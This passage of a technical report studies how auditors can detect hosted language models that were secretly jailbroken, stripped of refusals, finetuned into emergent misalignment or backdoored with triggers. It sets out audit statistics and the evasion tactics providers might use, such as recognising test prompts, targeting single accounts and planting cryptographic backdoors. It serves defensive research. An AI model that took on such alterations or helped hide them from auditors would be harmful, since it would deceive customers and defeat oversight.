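| Edited model | Refusals left per 100 harmful prompts | KL divergence on harmless prompts (nats) |
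|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 2 | 0.076 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 16 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 1.646 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 54 | 1.605 |

Across the eight models, those that kept the most refusals after editing had also drifted furthest in their harmless answers (correlation 0.87). This makes auditing harder, because a provider would choose to serve a successful edit, and successful edits barely changed harmless answers. Eight models is a small sample, though, and Zephyr had little safety training to remove.

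Young's 2026 study covers newer and larger models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and uses a judge model to count refusals of 972 harmful prompts. The ten original models refused between 56% and 90% of the prompts. Some of the 42 edited versions almost never refused (one version of Gemma-4-31B refused 0.6%, down from 89.3%), while others showed no reduction in refusals. Some edited versions that other people had already published did better than Young's own. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused only 1.4%, and its average benchmark score was within a percentage point of the original's.

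Young measured drift by computing how much less probable the original models' answers to 350 harmless prompts were under the edited models. The difference was between 0.004 and 0.279 nats per token, which adds up over an answer. At 0.1 nats per token, an edited model is about 22,000 times less likely than the original to produce a typical 100-token answer from the original. Detecting this is harder than the ratio suggests, because the auditor doesn't know the edited model's probabilities. A method such as Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test has to use only the reference model's probabilities, and small differences in precision or software between honest hosts also add up over an answer.

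Benchmarks are little help in detecting these edits. Across the 42 models, the average over five benchmarks changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. In the 2024 experiments, Llama-3 70B scored 79.9% on MMLU before the edit and 79.8% after it, a smaller gap than Cai and colleagues found between a full-precision copy and an 8-bit one. TruthfulQA was again the exception. Scores on it fell by 1 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to what models refuse. Occasionally an edit lowers a score much more. One tool cut Yi-1.5-9B's score on school maths problems from 70.9% to 52.1%, while another slightly raised it.

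A drop in needless refusals seems to be a much better sign of editing. Most safety-trained models refuse some harmless requests that sound dangerous, and these refusals became significantly rarer in 41 of Young's 42 edited models. An auditor could therefore find evidence of the edit without sending any harmful requests.

An auditor's system prompt can hide the effect of the edit. The edited Llama-2 7B fulfilled 79.9% of the harmful requests in the benchmark that Arditi and colleagues used when it had no system prompt, but 22.6% with Llama's default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. The edited Qwen models behaved about the same either way. It would be sensible to test a suspect service both with and without a system prompt.

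### Narrow training with broad effects

Finetuning can do more than remove refusals. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For instance, it asserted that AIs should enslave humans and suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1 showed it in about half of its answers, and weaker models hardly showed it at all.

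Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. The researchers therefore suggested that the model learns the intent the examples imply as well as their content.

Jailbroken models, which were finetuned to stop refusing, complied with harmful requests but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models became broadly misaligned but typically still refused explicitly harmful requests. An audit that used only borderline questions could therefore detect the jailbroken models and miss the insecure-code ones.

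Other kinds of data have the same effect, including bad medical advice and number sequences full of figures such as 666. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), finetuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a misalignment rate of 27.7% and a coherence score of 85.9. The coherence score rose to 96.3 when an intervention during training prevented the misalignment, so these variants may also write slightly less coherently.

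The exact rates deserve some caution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate shifts substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the behaviour also varies across questions. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers, even from models that had previously seemed unaffected, when they asked for answers in the form of Python code, which resembled the training data.

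If the original model never gives misaligned answers, a single one is strong evidence of an altered variant. If the variant gives them 20% of the time, ten answers have an 89% chance of including at least one. If the host sends only one request in 20 to the variant, the rate falls to 1%, and the auditor needs about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one. An auditor who asks everyday questions would presumably need even more, since these rates come from questions that researchers selected.

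### Variants that wait for a trigger

All the variants described so far misbehave on some questions that an auditor might think to ask. Qi and colleagues also finetuned a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful instructions only when a few particular words followed them. With those words, 63.3% of its answers got the worst rating. Without them, 4.2% did, compared with 1.8% for the original model. That is about 14 answers out of 330 compared with six, a difference small enough to be chance. This model would probably pass a refusal test that would expose an ordinary jailbreak finetune within a few questions.

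Betley and colleagues produced models whose emergent misalignment appears only when the user's message contains a trigger. A cipher can also serve as the trigger. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built nine variants that behave normally on plain text but answer harmful requests when both the request and the answer are in cipher. An auditor who sends only plain-text questions would see nothing wrong with any of the nine.

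Triggers can also arise by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that common remedies for emergent misalignment can leave a model that still misbehaves when the context has certain features. A host that finetunes a model, notices the misbehaviour, retrains the model and sees it pass the usual questions might then serve a triggered variant without knowing it. The paper also cites earlier models with deliberate triggers, whose triggered behaviour persisted through supervised finetuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. More testing can help against a careless trigger, but some backdoors provably evade every efficient test.

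### Asking the model about itself

Asking the served model what it is, the simplest check, is nearly useless here because an altered variant starts from the declared model and will normally give that model's name. Arditi and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that erasing the refusal direction did not change a model's personality outside refusals.

Asking a model about unusual behaviour works little better. Shenoy and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to have known hidden behaviours, then asked them whether they did anything unusual. The models described the behaviour less than 10% of the time, and the larger models did no better than the small ones. Two other models, trained by their makers not to disclose their behaviours, never disclosed them. A third had dozens of trained-in habits and disclosed two.

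The researchers got much better results by attaching an adapter trained to make a model report what it has learned. With it, they identified the missing refusals in seven of the nine cipher variants in at least one of five attempts. This method requires access to the weights, so a host could use it to check its own servers, but an outside auditor could not.

The table sets the variants side by side. Entries marked "presumably" are inferences, not measurements.

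| Variant | What is altered | Ordinary prompts affected | Effect on refusals | Effect on benchmarks | Self-identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden jailbreak | Text added to the request | Potentially all, in tone and wording | None to large; Qwen 72B went from answering 8.5% of harmful requests to 42.2% | Sometimes a steep fall in accuracy | Presumably the declared name, unless the hidden text changes it |
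| Finetuned on harmful examples | Weights | Presumably all, slightly | Nearly gone; GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8% | Little change, but lower on TruthfulQA | Presumably the declared name |
| Finetuned on harmless data | Weights | Presumably all, towards the style of the data | Clearly weaker in 84 of 138 copies | No figures | Presumably the declared name |
| Refusals removed by editing | Weights | All, by 0.004–0.279 nats per token | From 89.3% to 0.6% at best, unchanged at worst | Average change of −4.2 to +0.9 points | No change in preliminary tests |
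| Emergent misalignment | Weights | Some; 20–50% of answers to selected open-ended questions | Mostly intact | Honesty score fell from 56.3% to 46.2% in one model | Presumably the declared name |
| Triggered misbehaviour | Weights | Almost none without the trigger | Near normal without the trigger; 63.3% harmful answers with it | No figures | Presumably the declared name; models seldom describe hidden behaviour |

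## The auditor's threat model as a statistical problem

Before choosing a test, an auditor has to make assumptions about which requests a dishonest provider alters, and how. These assumptions are the threat model, which determines how many requests the test needs and which prompts to send. The usual threat model assumes the provider wants to save money, and it needs several changes to fit a provider that serves a jailbroken or maliciously finetuned variant.

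### Cheating to save money

Cai and colleagues describe four things a provider might do to cut costs without getting caught. It can serve a quantized copy of the declared model, with weights stored at lower precision, and count on the difference being too small to detect in a limited sample. It can send each request at random to either the declared model or a cheaper one. It can compare incoming prompts with published benchmarks and with questions such as "What model are you?", and send only the matches to the declared model. Finally, it can withhold metadata. Several major providers removed or restricted an API setting after researchers showed that it let outsiders reconstruct a model's full output probabilities, though they may have done so to protect their models from copying. An undisclosed temperature also makes substitution harder to detect, because an auditor who measures a low benchmark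 score can't tell whether a cheaper model or a higher temperature caused it.

Quantization is of little use to a provider that wants to change the model's behaviour. The other three methods hide a jailbreak as well as they hide a cheaper model, and they cost a jailbreaking provider less. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model to save money has to keep the expensive one available to answer any test it recognises. A provider that jailbreaks the declared model with a hidden prompt is already running that model, so it only has to leave out the prompt when it recognises a test.

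### The served model as a mixture

Zhu and colleagues put the problem in a form that covers both motives. Write π_ref(y | x) for the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_alt and π_served for the same probability under the altered variant and the served model. The null hypothesis is that π_served(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) for every prompt x. The alternative is that the two differ on at least one prompt. A provider that alters some of its answers serves a mixture:

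π_served(y | x) = (1 − q(x)) · π_ref(y | x) + q(x) · π_alt(y | x)

Here q(x) is the altered share among requests with prompt x, which may depend on the prompt and on what the customer sent earlier. Under random mixing, q(x) is the same for all prompts. A provider that treats known tests specially sets q(x) to 0 on those tests and higher elsewhere. With a backdoor, q(x) is 1 on prompts that contain the trigger and 0 on the rest.

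The auditor's power depends on the average of q(x) over the prompts the auditor sends, while the harm depends on its average over the prompts customers send. If the auditor uses only published benchmarks, the first average could be 0 while the second is 1.

The null hypothesis also covers every possible prompt, but an audit tries only a few, so passing means only that no difference appeared on those few. Cai and colleagues use a narrower null that covers only the prompts a particular user would send. This arguably suits a customer, who has no reason to care about answers to prompts its staff will never send. An official who acts for all customers needs the broader null.

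### The smallest share worth altering

Suppose the declared model costs a provider $10 per thousand requests and a substitute costs $2. Sending a share q of requests to the substitute saves $8q per thousand. The provider saves $4, or 40% of its costs, at q = 50%, but only eight cents at q = 1%, which hardly justifies the risk of exposure. An auditor who worries only about cost-cutting can therefore ignore very small shares. *KBF* (2026), a method for auditing relays, assumes this motive. In simulations it caught 95% of the relays that sent 15% of their requests to a cheaper model, which is probably good enough for detecting cost-cutting.

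A malicious provider may gain as much from altering a few answers as from altering many, for example by planting a flaw in one company's code. The auditor then can't assume a minimum share of altered answers when designing the test, and can't rule out alteration however many clean answers it collects. Some other non-financial motives do require frequent changes. A host that wants to please customers who dislike refusals has to change the answers to most of the requests that the ordinary model would refuse.

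### How many requests an audit needs

Detection is easiest when the declared model would never give the altered answer, so the auditor recognises it on sight. If the provider sends each request to the altered variant independently with probability q, the chance that n requests all miss it is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q). For 95% confidence of seeing at least one altered answer, the auditor needs 29 requests at q = 10%, 299 at 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%. For small q, n is close to 3/q.

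The formula also gives an upper limit on how often a relay alters answers when an audit finds no alterations. Wu and colleagues screened 3,332 answers to harmless coding and set-up requests and found no confirmed cases of injected content. If a single relay had returned all of these answers, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that it altered fewer than 0.09% of its answers to such requests. If the answers were instead spread evenly over the study's 20 relays, each relay would have returned about 167, and the limit for any one relay would be 1.8%. Neither limit covers a relay that alters only its answers to other kinds of request.

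Often a check can catch an altered answer only some of the time. If it does so with probability r, the auditor needs about 3/(qr) requests. *IMMACULATE* treats a 1% chance of catching each altered request as enough for random audits, which at q = 10% means 2,995 requests. Over that many requests, a check that wrongly flagged one honest request in 1,000 would produce about three false positives per audit. *IMMACULATE* reports a false positive rate of fewer than one in 100,000, so an honest provider would be flagged in at most 3% of audits. At q = 0.1%, however, the check would catch an altered answer in only about one request in 100,000, so false positives could be about as common as true detections.

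The hardest case is a variant whose answers the declared model could also have given, only with different frequencies. No single answer then proves anything. Zhu and colleagues' test ranks each served answer among the reference model's own answers to the same prompt and scales the rank to lie between 0 and 1. If the provider is honest, the rank is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so the chance that it falls below u is u. Call that chance F(u) for the altered variant alone. For the mixture it is

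(1 − q) · u + q · F(u) = u + q · (F(u) − u).

The Cramér–von Mises distance measures how far ranks depart from an even spread by squaring the gap at each u and averaging over all u. The gap here is q · (F(u) − u), so the distance is q² times what it would be if the provider altered every answer. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed false-alarm rate and power, the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to this distance when the distance is small, so it grows as 1/q². Informally, n requests contain about nq altered answers, while chance variation among the rest grows as √n. The alteration stands out only if nq is at least comparable to √n, which again requires n to grow as 1/q².

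The table gives the number of requests needed for each kind of answer. The second row is for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power, using the borderline questions from the earlier example, which the reference model answers one time in ten and the jailbroken variant always answers. The third row assumes that 100 prompts would be enough if the provider altered every answer.

| What the altered answers are like | q = 10% | q = 1% | q = 0.1% |
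|---|---|---|---|
| The declared model never gives them | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| The declared model gives them one time in ten | about 160 | about 12,500 | about 1.2 million |
| Only the overall distribution differs | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |

An auditor should therefore look for prompts on which the reference model almost never behaves as the altered variant would. Choosing prompts that lower the reference model's rate of that behavior from one in ten to nearly zero saves more requests than any improvement to the statistics.

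A better statistic can't remove these limits. Lu and colleagues prove that a test with false-alarm rate α has power of at most α + √(N · D / 2), where N is the number of independent answers and D is the KL divergence between the served model and an honest configuration. In the example of the harmless question, answers open with "Sure" 60% of the time in the original model and 70% in the altered one. Any test with a 5% false-alarm rate then needs at least 75 answers to reach 95% power if the provider serves all of them from the altered model, and about 7,800 if it serves a tenth of them that way.

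An audit's power, meaning its probability of catching a provider that alters answers, has a proven ceiling even when the altered answers are obvious. If the provider alters each of N answers independently with probability q, an audit with false-alarm rate α has power of at most α + 1 − (1 − q)^N. For 100 calls with q = 1% and α = 5%, the ceiling is 68%.

### Larger samples also find honest differences

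An auditor who sends enough requests to detect a 1% alteration will also detect harmless differences. Lu and colleagues prove that if an honest provider's configuration differs at all from the auditor's single reference, any test able to detect that difference will almost certainly flag the provider once the sample is large enough.

Suppose running the model on different hardware shifts the ranks by 1% as much as a jailbreak does. An honest host with that hardware is then as far from the reference as a provider that jailbreaks 1% of its requests. The auditor can't tell the two apart by distance alone, even with more requests, so the auditor has to examine which answers changed.

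Lu and colleagues also bound how much small numerical differences can raise the false-alarm rate of tests that check every token. The increase is at most the difference between the provider's and the auditor's probabilities, summed over all tokens. If that difference is 0.001% per token, the false-alarm rate rises by at most three percentage points over 100 answers of 30 tokens each. With 10,000 such answers, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the false-alarm rate.

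A composite null protects honest providers from this, but Lu and colleagues prove that a longer list of permitted configurations can only lower the attainable power. Suppose the list includes a documented system prompt that makes the model answer security testers frankly. A jailbroken variant may behave almost exactly like the model with that prompt, so an auditor who relies on answers to security questions would have little chance of detecting it.

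*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) illustrates how the assumed motive affects which changes a test is designed to flag. The paper addresses covert replacement of the underlying model, so its audit should flag a replacement but not an honest change of temperature, and in the reported tests it mostly does so. An auditor looking for hidden prompts would need to check that such a test also flags a jailbreak of the same model.

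### Triggers, accounts and dates

All of these sample sizes assume that the auditor's requests sometimes reach the altered variant. If q(x) = 0 for every prompt the auditor sends, the answers have the same distribution as an honest provider's. Any decision rule then flags the provider as often as it would flag an honest one, so its power equals its false-alarm rate. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has 5% power, however many prompts the auditor sends.

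An auditor is unlikely to find a rare trigger phrase by chance. If the phrase occurs in one in a million ordinary requests, the auditor needs about three million ordinary prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

For malicious providers, it makes sense to let q also depend on the customer u and the time t, giving q(x, u, t). If the provider targets a single customer, an auditor with a separate account learns nothing, but that customer could still find the change by running the audit from its own account.

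Sending many requests in one session also weakens an audit, because some systems send a whole session to one machine. If 1% of sessions reach the altered variant, 299 requests in one session have a 1% chance of reaching it, compared with 95% for 299 requests in separate sessions.

To catch a change that lasts a day, the auditor has to test every day. At a 5% false-alarm rate, daily tests would flag an honest provider about 18 times a year. The auditor can avoid most of these false alarms with a stricter threshold. In the test with 20 borderline questions, flagging the provider only if the model answers nine or more has a false-alarm rate of 0.006% per test, or about 2% over a year of daily tests. On the first day, the test would still catch a hidden prompt that made the model answer all 20 questions. The stricter threshold mainly reduces the test's power to detect partial changes, such as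 a jailbreak on a quarter of requests.

### Sample size and the model's confidence

Zhu and colleagues also prove how the sample size depends on how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are. They assume that these probabilities follow Zipf's law, so that the k-th most likely token has probability k^(−s) / ζ(s), where s is greater than 1 and ζ(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The most likely token has 61% of the probability at s = 2, 96% at s = 5, and 99.9% at s = 10. They call large exponents "extreme heavy-tailedness", although a large exponent puts nearly all the probability on one token.

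The theorems cover two ways to alter a model. A reparameterisation changes s to s + ε, which makes likely tokens slightly more or less likely but keeps their order. A reordering draws a token at random according to its probability and swaps it with the most likely one. The table shows how the number of prompts sufficient for a fixed power grows, without the constant factors, which the theorems don't specify.

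| Alteration | s close to 1 | s large |
|---|---|---|
| Reparameterisation | (s − 1)² / ε² | s⁵ / ε² |
| Reordering | constant | 2^s |

In the large-s formulas, raising s from 5 to 10 multiplies the required sample size by 32 for both alterations. When a model is nearly certain of its next token, the token it picks carries little information, so the auditor should prefer prompts that allow many different answers. A low temperature makes the problem worse. Sampling at temperature 0.5 instead of 1 squares each probability before rescaling, which doubles s.

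The assumption may not hold, because Zipf's law describes how often words occur across a body of text, and next-token probabilities after a particular prompt need not follow it. Neither alteration looks much like a jailbreak, which can change the first few tokens of some answers drastically and leave others nearly unchanged. Zhu and colleagues say that real attacks usually combine the two alterations and tend to be easier to detect than either alone. The theorems are more useful for choosing prompts than for calculating a budget.

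### What the theory of undetectable backdoors covers

The strongest negative result concerns backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier to approve or reject loan applications. They prove that the company can plant a backdoor that the bank cannot find. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can then slightly change any application to reverse the decision on it.

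The construction uses digital signatures, which are produced with a secret key and checked with a public key. The backdoored classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves like the original. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. Seeing some signed inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

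This works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. Such functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. The guarantee applies to an observer who can only send queries, so an inspector who reads the code might notice the signature check.

Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it is possible for two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer of random features. Their proofs don't cover large language models. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the other assumes that a sparse pattern is hard to find in noisy data. In both, the attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses.

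The result also does not cover ordinary jailbroken variants. Its definition of undetectability requires that inputs activating the backdoor almost never occur in normal data. A variant that answers borderline questions differs from the declared model on prompts that anyone can write, so the theorem gives no reason to think the variant is hard to detect.

A signature-based backdoor would suit an attacker who can put text in front of the model, for example in a web page that a customer's assistant reads. It wouldn't help a provider influence unsuspecting customers, because they will never type a valid signature by accident. A provider that wants to target one customer doesn't need cryptography, because it can check which account sent the request.

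A later theorem limits what an attacker can achieve through training data alone. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that an attacker installs only by labelling training examples, some with the trigger and some without. Training on those examples is a way to learn the rule that defines the trigger, so a defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the procedure and recover the rule.

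The theorem would help a host that has found a maliciously finetuned model on its servers and collected enough examples of the trigger. An outside auditor has neither the weights nor the examples. Kaneko also addresses only how to reconstruct a trigger, not how to detect that a model has one. It doesn't cover the 2022 constructions, because they put the secret into the model in other ways.

A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) proves that this is possible for some tasks using only queries to the model. The paper's methods depend on mathematical structure in the correct answers, which open-ended conversation presumably lacks.

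### The extended threat model

An audit for jailbroken and maliciously finetuned variants should state its assumptions on four points that a cost-saving threat model can mostly leave out:

- What the provider may alter. This includes the finished answer as well as the weights, prompts, settings and filters behind it. An auditor who reads only the prose would miss an altered tool call (an instruction for the customer's software to run something).
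- For whom and when. The alteration may affect everyone, or only one account, topic, date or trigger. Wu and colleagues assume that a relay may vary its behaviour by account, by prompt or when it recognises a test. They add that single requests can miss changes that appear only in long conversations or when the model uses credentials and tools.
- Who alters it. A host can change anything, whereas a relay can't change the weights of a proprietary model. An intruder may control only one component and may not know that audits take place, in which case test prompts get no special treatment.
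- What counts as legitimate variation. The auditor should fix the list of permitted precisions, system prompts, filters and fallback models before looking at any answers.

### Ordinary-looking prompts and safety probes

Zhu and colleagues want audit prompts to look like ordinary traffic, so that a provider can't pick them out and send them to the genuine model. But a jailbroken variant differs most from the declared model on borderline questions, which are rare in ordinary traffic and easy for a filter to spot. Prompts that reveal more about refusals therefore tend to be easier to recognise.

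The 20-question test loses power as the provider recognises more of its questions. Suppose a provider jailbreaks every request except those it recognises as tests. If it recognises none of the borderline questions, the test catches it every time. If it recognises three-quarters of them, it jailbreaks only 25% of the test questions, and the power falls to 83%. If it recognises nine in ten, the power is 33%, and if it recognises all of them, the test flags it no more often than it flags an honest provider.

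Providers can also train models to pass identity checks, so an auditor shouldn't treat a correct fingerprint as proof that nothing has changed.

The wording of a test affects how easily a provider can recognise it. Lu and colleagues found that a simple text classifier given ten leaked audits recognised at least 99.6% of audits built from invented coding tasks, but at most 1.1% of those built from real bug reports in the projects that other customers were working on. An auditor testing refusals could similarly rewrite real customers' questions instead of taking questions from a published benchmark. Mixing 20 such questions into 980 ordinary requests makes them less conspicuous but requires 50 times as many requests. The auditor could also ask harmless questions that sound dangerous, since models with their refusals removed answer more of these too.

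How much a provider gains by evading borderline questions depends on its goal. A provider that slants product advice can answer all of them with the genuine model and lose nothing. A provider that jailbreaks the model to please customers who dislike refusals can't do this, because those customers ask borderline questions too and would get the refusals that the jailbreak was meant to remove. It can safely evade only the test questions and auditor accounts that it can tell apart from those customers, so the auditor's questions should resemble theirs more than they resemble average traffic.

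## Detection experiments with ordinary prompts

Several tests avoid recognisable questions by sending only everyday prompts and comparing the provider's answers with a reference model's. They work only if the alteration changes everyday answers, as hidden instructions and finetuning often do. In laboratory experiments, 100 everyday prompts were enough to catch crude jailbreaks and small finetunes. The tests may do much worse when the auditor has to allow for all the ways honest hosts differ.

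### Identity questions and text classifiers

Cai and colleagues examined two simpler checks, one of which is to ask the model what it is. The replies give only the model's family and developer, and a system prompt can override them. An altered variant belongs to the same family as the declared model, so an auditor can't distinguish the two even from truthful replies.

The other check is a text classifier, a program trained to identify which model wrote a passage. Earlier classifiers told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues used classifiers to tell original models from their quantized copies, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

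A jailbreak or a finetune may change a model's wording more than quantization does, so a classifier might detect either more reliably. But training the classifier requires examples of the altered model's writing, which the auditor doesn't have before catching the provider. A weak classifier would also need many answers. If it labels 52% of the altered model's answers and 50% of the genuine model's answers as altered, the auditor needs almost 7,000 answers for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power, even if every answer comes from the altered model.

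### Maximum mean discrepancy

An auditor can compare a set of answers from the provider with a set from the reference model, rather than classifying answers one at a time. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) collects about ten answers per prompt from each. If the provider is serving the reference model, answers from different sets should resemble each other as much as answers from the same set do.

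Their preferred measure of resemblance is the share of positions at which two answers have the same token. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the average resemblance within the reference pile, plus the average within the served pile, minus twice the average across piles. If answers agree at 24% of positions within each pile and at 20% across piles, the MMD is 0.24 + 0.24 − 0.40 = 0.08. Chance alone produces some discrepancy. To find out how much, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the piles several hundred times and recompute the MMD each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original.

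Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short fragments of Wikipedia articles, with up to 50 tokens per answer. With 250 answers in each sample, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked copies (a watermark is a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). Those results compare tokens, but many APIs return only text. When the test compared characters instead, it still caught a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B every time, but it caught an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, barely more than the 5% false-alarm rate.

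The finetuning results are more useful for finding altered variants. The researchers trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples at a very low learning rate. After one pass through the data, or 42 weight updates, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts were encyclopedia fragments. Finetuning a model to misbehave on one subject may therefore detectably change its answers on others.

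Testing with ordinary prompts might help detect a variant that waits for a trigger, since the training that installs the trigger probably changes other answers a little. Gao and colleagues did not test such a variant. A provider could also penalise these changes during training to keep everyday answers close to the original model's.

An MMD audit sends the same prompt ten times, which a provider can notice. The test is also sensitive to trivial formatting. It flagged every audit of one commercial endpoint that left out the space at the start of each answer, and restoring the space cut the rate to 21%. The test also does poorly when the provider alters only some answers. Cai and colleagues found that its power fell to about the false-alarm rate when a substitute model handled a fifth of requests.

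### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues designed their test to need only one request per prompt. The auditor repeatedly samples a local copy of the declared model instead, so the provider can't see the repetition.

The auditor first gives each answer a score. At every position in the answer, the reference model ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the auditor records the rank of the token that the provider returned. The score is the average of the natural logarithms of these ranks. For example, if an answer has five tokens with ranks 1, 1, 3, 1 and 8, the logarithms are 0, 0, 1.10, 0 and 2.08, and the score is 0.64. The score is 0 when every token is the reference model's top-ranked one, and high when many tokens are unlikely.

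Zhu and colleagues chose this score, which they call log-rank, after comparing it with four others on pairs of original and modified models. The others included the plain log-probability of the answer. Log-rank best distinguished the modified models from the originals. However, a variant that gives different but equally surprising answers would get the same scores as the original.

A score of 0.64 means little by itself, because some prompts invite more surprising answers than others. The auditor therefore generates m = 100 answers to the same prompt with the reference model, scores them in the same way, and finds where the provider's answer falls among them:

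r = (number of lower scores + U × number of equal scores) / m

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Ties are common because a model that gives one continuation a very high probability may generate the same 30 tokens repeatedly. If 84 reference answers score below 0.64, two score exactly 0.64 and U is 0.5, then r = (84 + 0.5 × 2) / 100 = 0.85.

An honest provider's ranks are spread about evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the prompt, so the auditor can pool the ranks from different prompts. With n ranks sorted from lowest to highest, the Cramér–von Mises statistic is

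ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²,

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest rank and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where it would be if the ranks were perfectly even. The table works this out for five prompts and two imaginary providers. The altered variant's ranks include the 0.85 from the example.

| Even spacing | Honest provider's rank | Squared gap | Altered variant's rank | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
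| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.0004 | 0.62 | 0.2704 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.0009 | 0.71 | 0.1681 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.85 | 0.1225 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.0036 | 0.93 | 0.0529 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.0064 |
| Sum | | 0.0075 | | 0.6203 |

Adding 1/(12 × 5), or 0.017, gives ω² = 0.024 for the honest provider and 0.637 for the altered variant. With five ranks, an honest provider's ω² exceeds about 0.45 only 5% of the time, so the auditor would flag the provider serving the altered variant. All its answers are more surprising than the reference model's typical answer, as one would expect if hidden instructions had changed how the model writes. A provider that secretly lowered the temperature would instead produce too many low ranks.

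### Hidden jailbreaks, finetuning and quantization

Zhu and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Each simulated audit used 100 prompts, a temperature of 0.5 and a limit of 30 tokens per answer. The provider answered each prompt once and the reference model answered it 100 times, so each audit needed 10,000 local answers. For comparison, the researchers tested MMD with 100 requests as well, sending ten prompts ten times each. They ran 500 audits at each altered share q, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

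They summarise each test by the area under its power curve, which is its average power as the altered share q runs from 0 to 1. A perfect test would score almost 1. A test with no ability to detect alteration would flag 5% of providers at every q and score 0.05.

An area of 0.89 means, roughly, that the test becomes reliable once the provider alters about a tenth of its answers. If power jumped from zero to 100% in one step, it would do so at q = 0.11, but real curves rise gradually. If power rose in a straight line from 5%, it would pass 50% at q = 0.11 and reach 100% at q = 0.23. On the same assumption, a test with an area of 0.75 would pass 50% only at about q = 0.25.

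The researchers used three jailbreak prompts that had circulated online, Dan, Anti-Dan and Evil-Bot, as hidden system prompts. The table shows areas for these and for quantized copies. The last column gives results for a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, another standard way to compare two sets of numbers. The researchers applied it to the log-rank scores without first ranking them prompt by prompt.

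| What the provider serves | Rank-based test | MMD | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B with a hidden jailbreak (three prompts) | 0.892–0.895 | 0.766–0.802 | 0.872–0.873 |
| Gemma-2-9B with a hidden jailbreak (three prompts) | 0.858–0.893 | 0.753–0.816 | 0.854–0.871 |
| Llama-3.2-3B in 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Mistral-7B in 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Gemma-2-9B in 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
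| Llama-3.2-3B in 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B in 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-2-9B in 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |

The jailbreaks were much easier to detect than quantization. The rank-based test did best on all six jailbreaks, but the KS test came close, even though it failed to detect most of the quantized copies. Jailbreaks like these seem to change the answers to ordinary prompts so much that the choice of test statistic hardly matters.

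For two of the three 8-bit models, the rank-based test's area was 0.049, about what flagging models at random 5% of the time would score. This is a failure for an auditor who suspects cost-cutting, but it may suit one who is looking for jailbreaks, because hosts often use 8-bit weights for legitimate reasons and the test rarely flags them. The test often flags 4-bit copies, however, so an auditor could mistake a host that compresses its models heavily for one that has changed their behaviour.

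Legitimate hardware differences also have a small effect. In comparisons of the same models on two kinds of GPU, the rank-based test flagged 6% to 9% of audits and MMD flagged 8% to 14%, although both should have flagged 5%.

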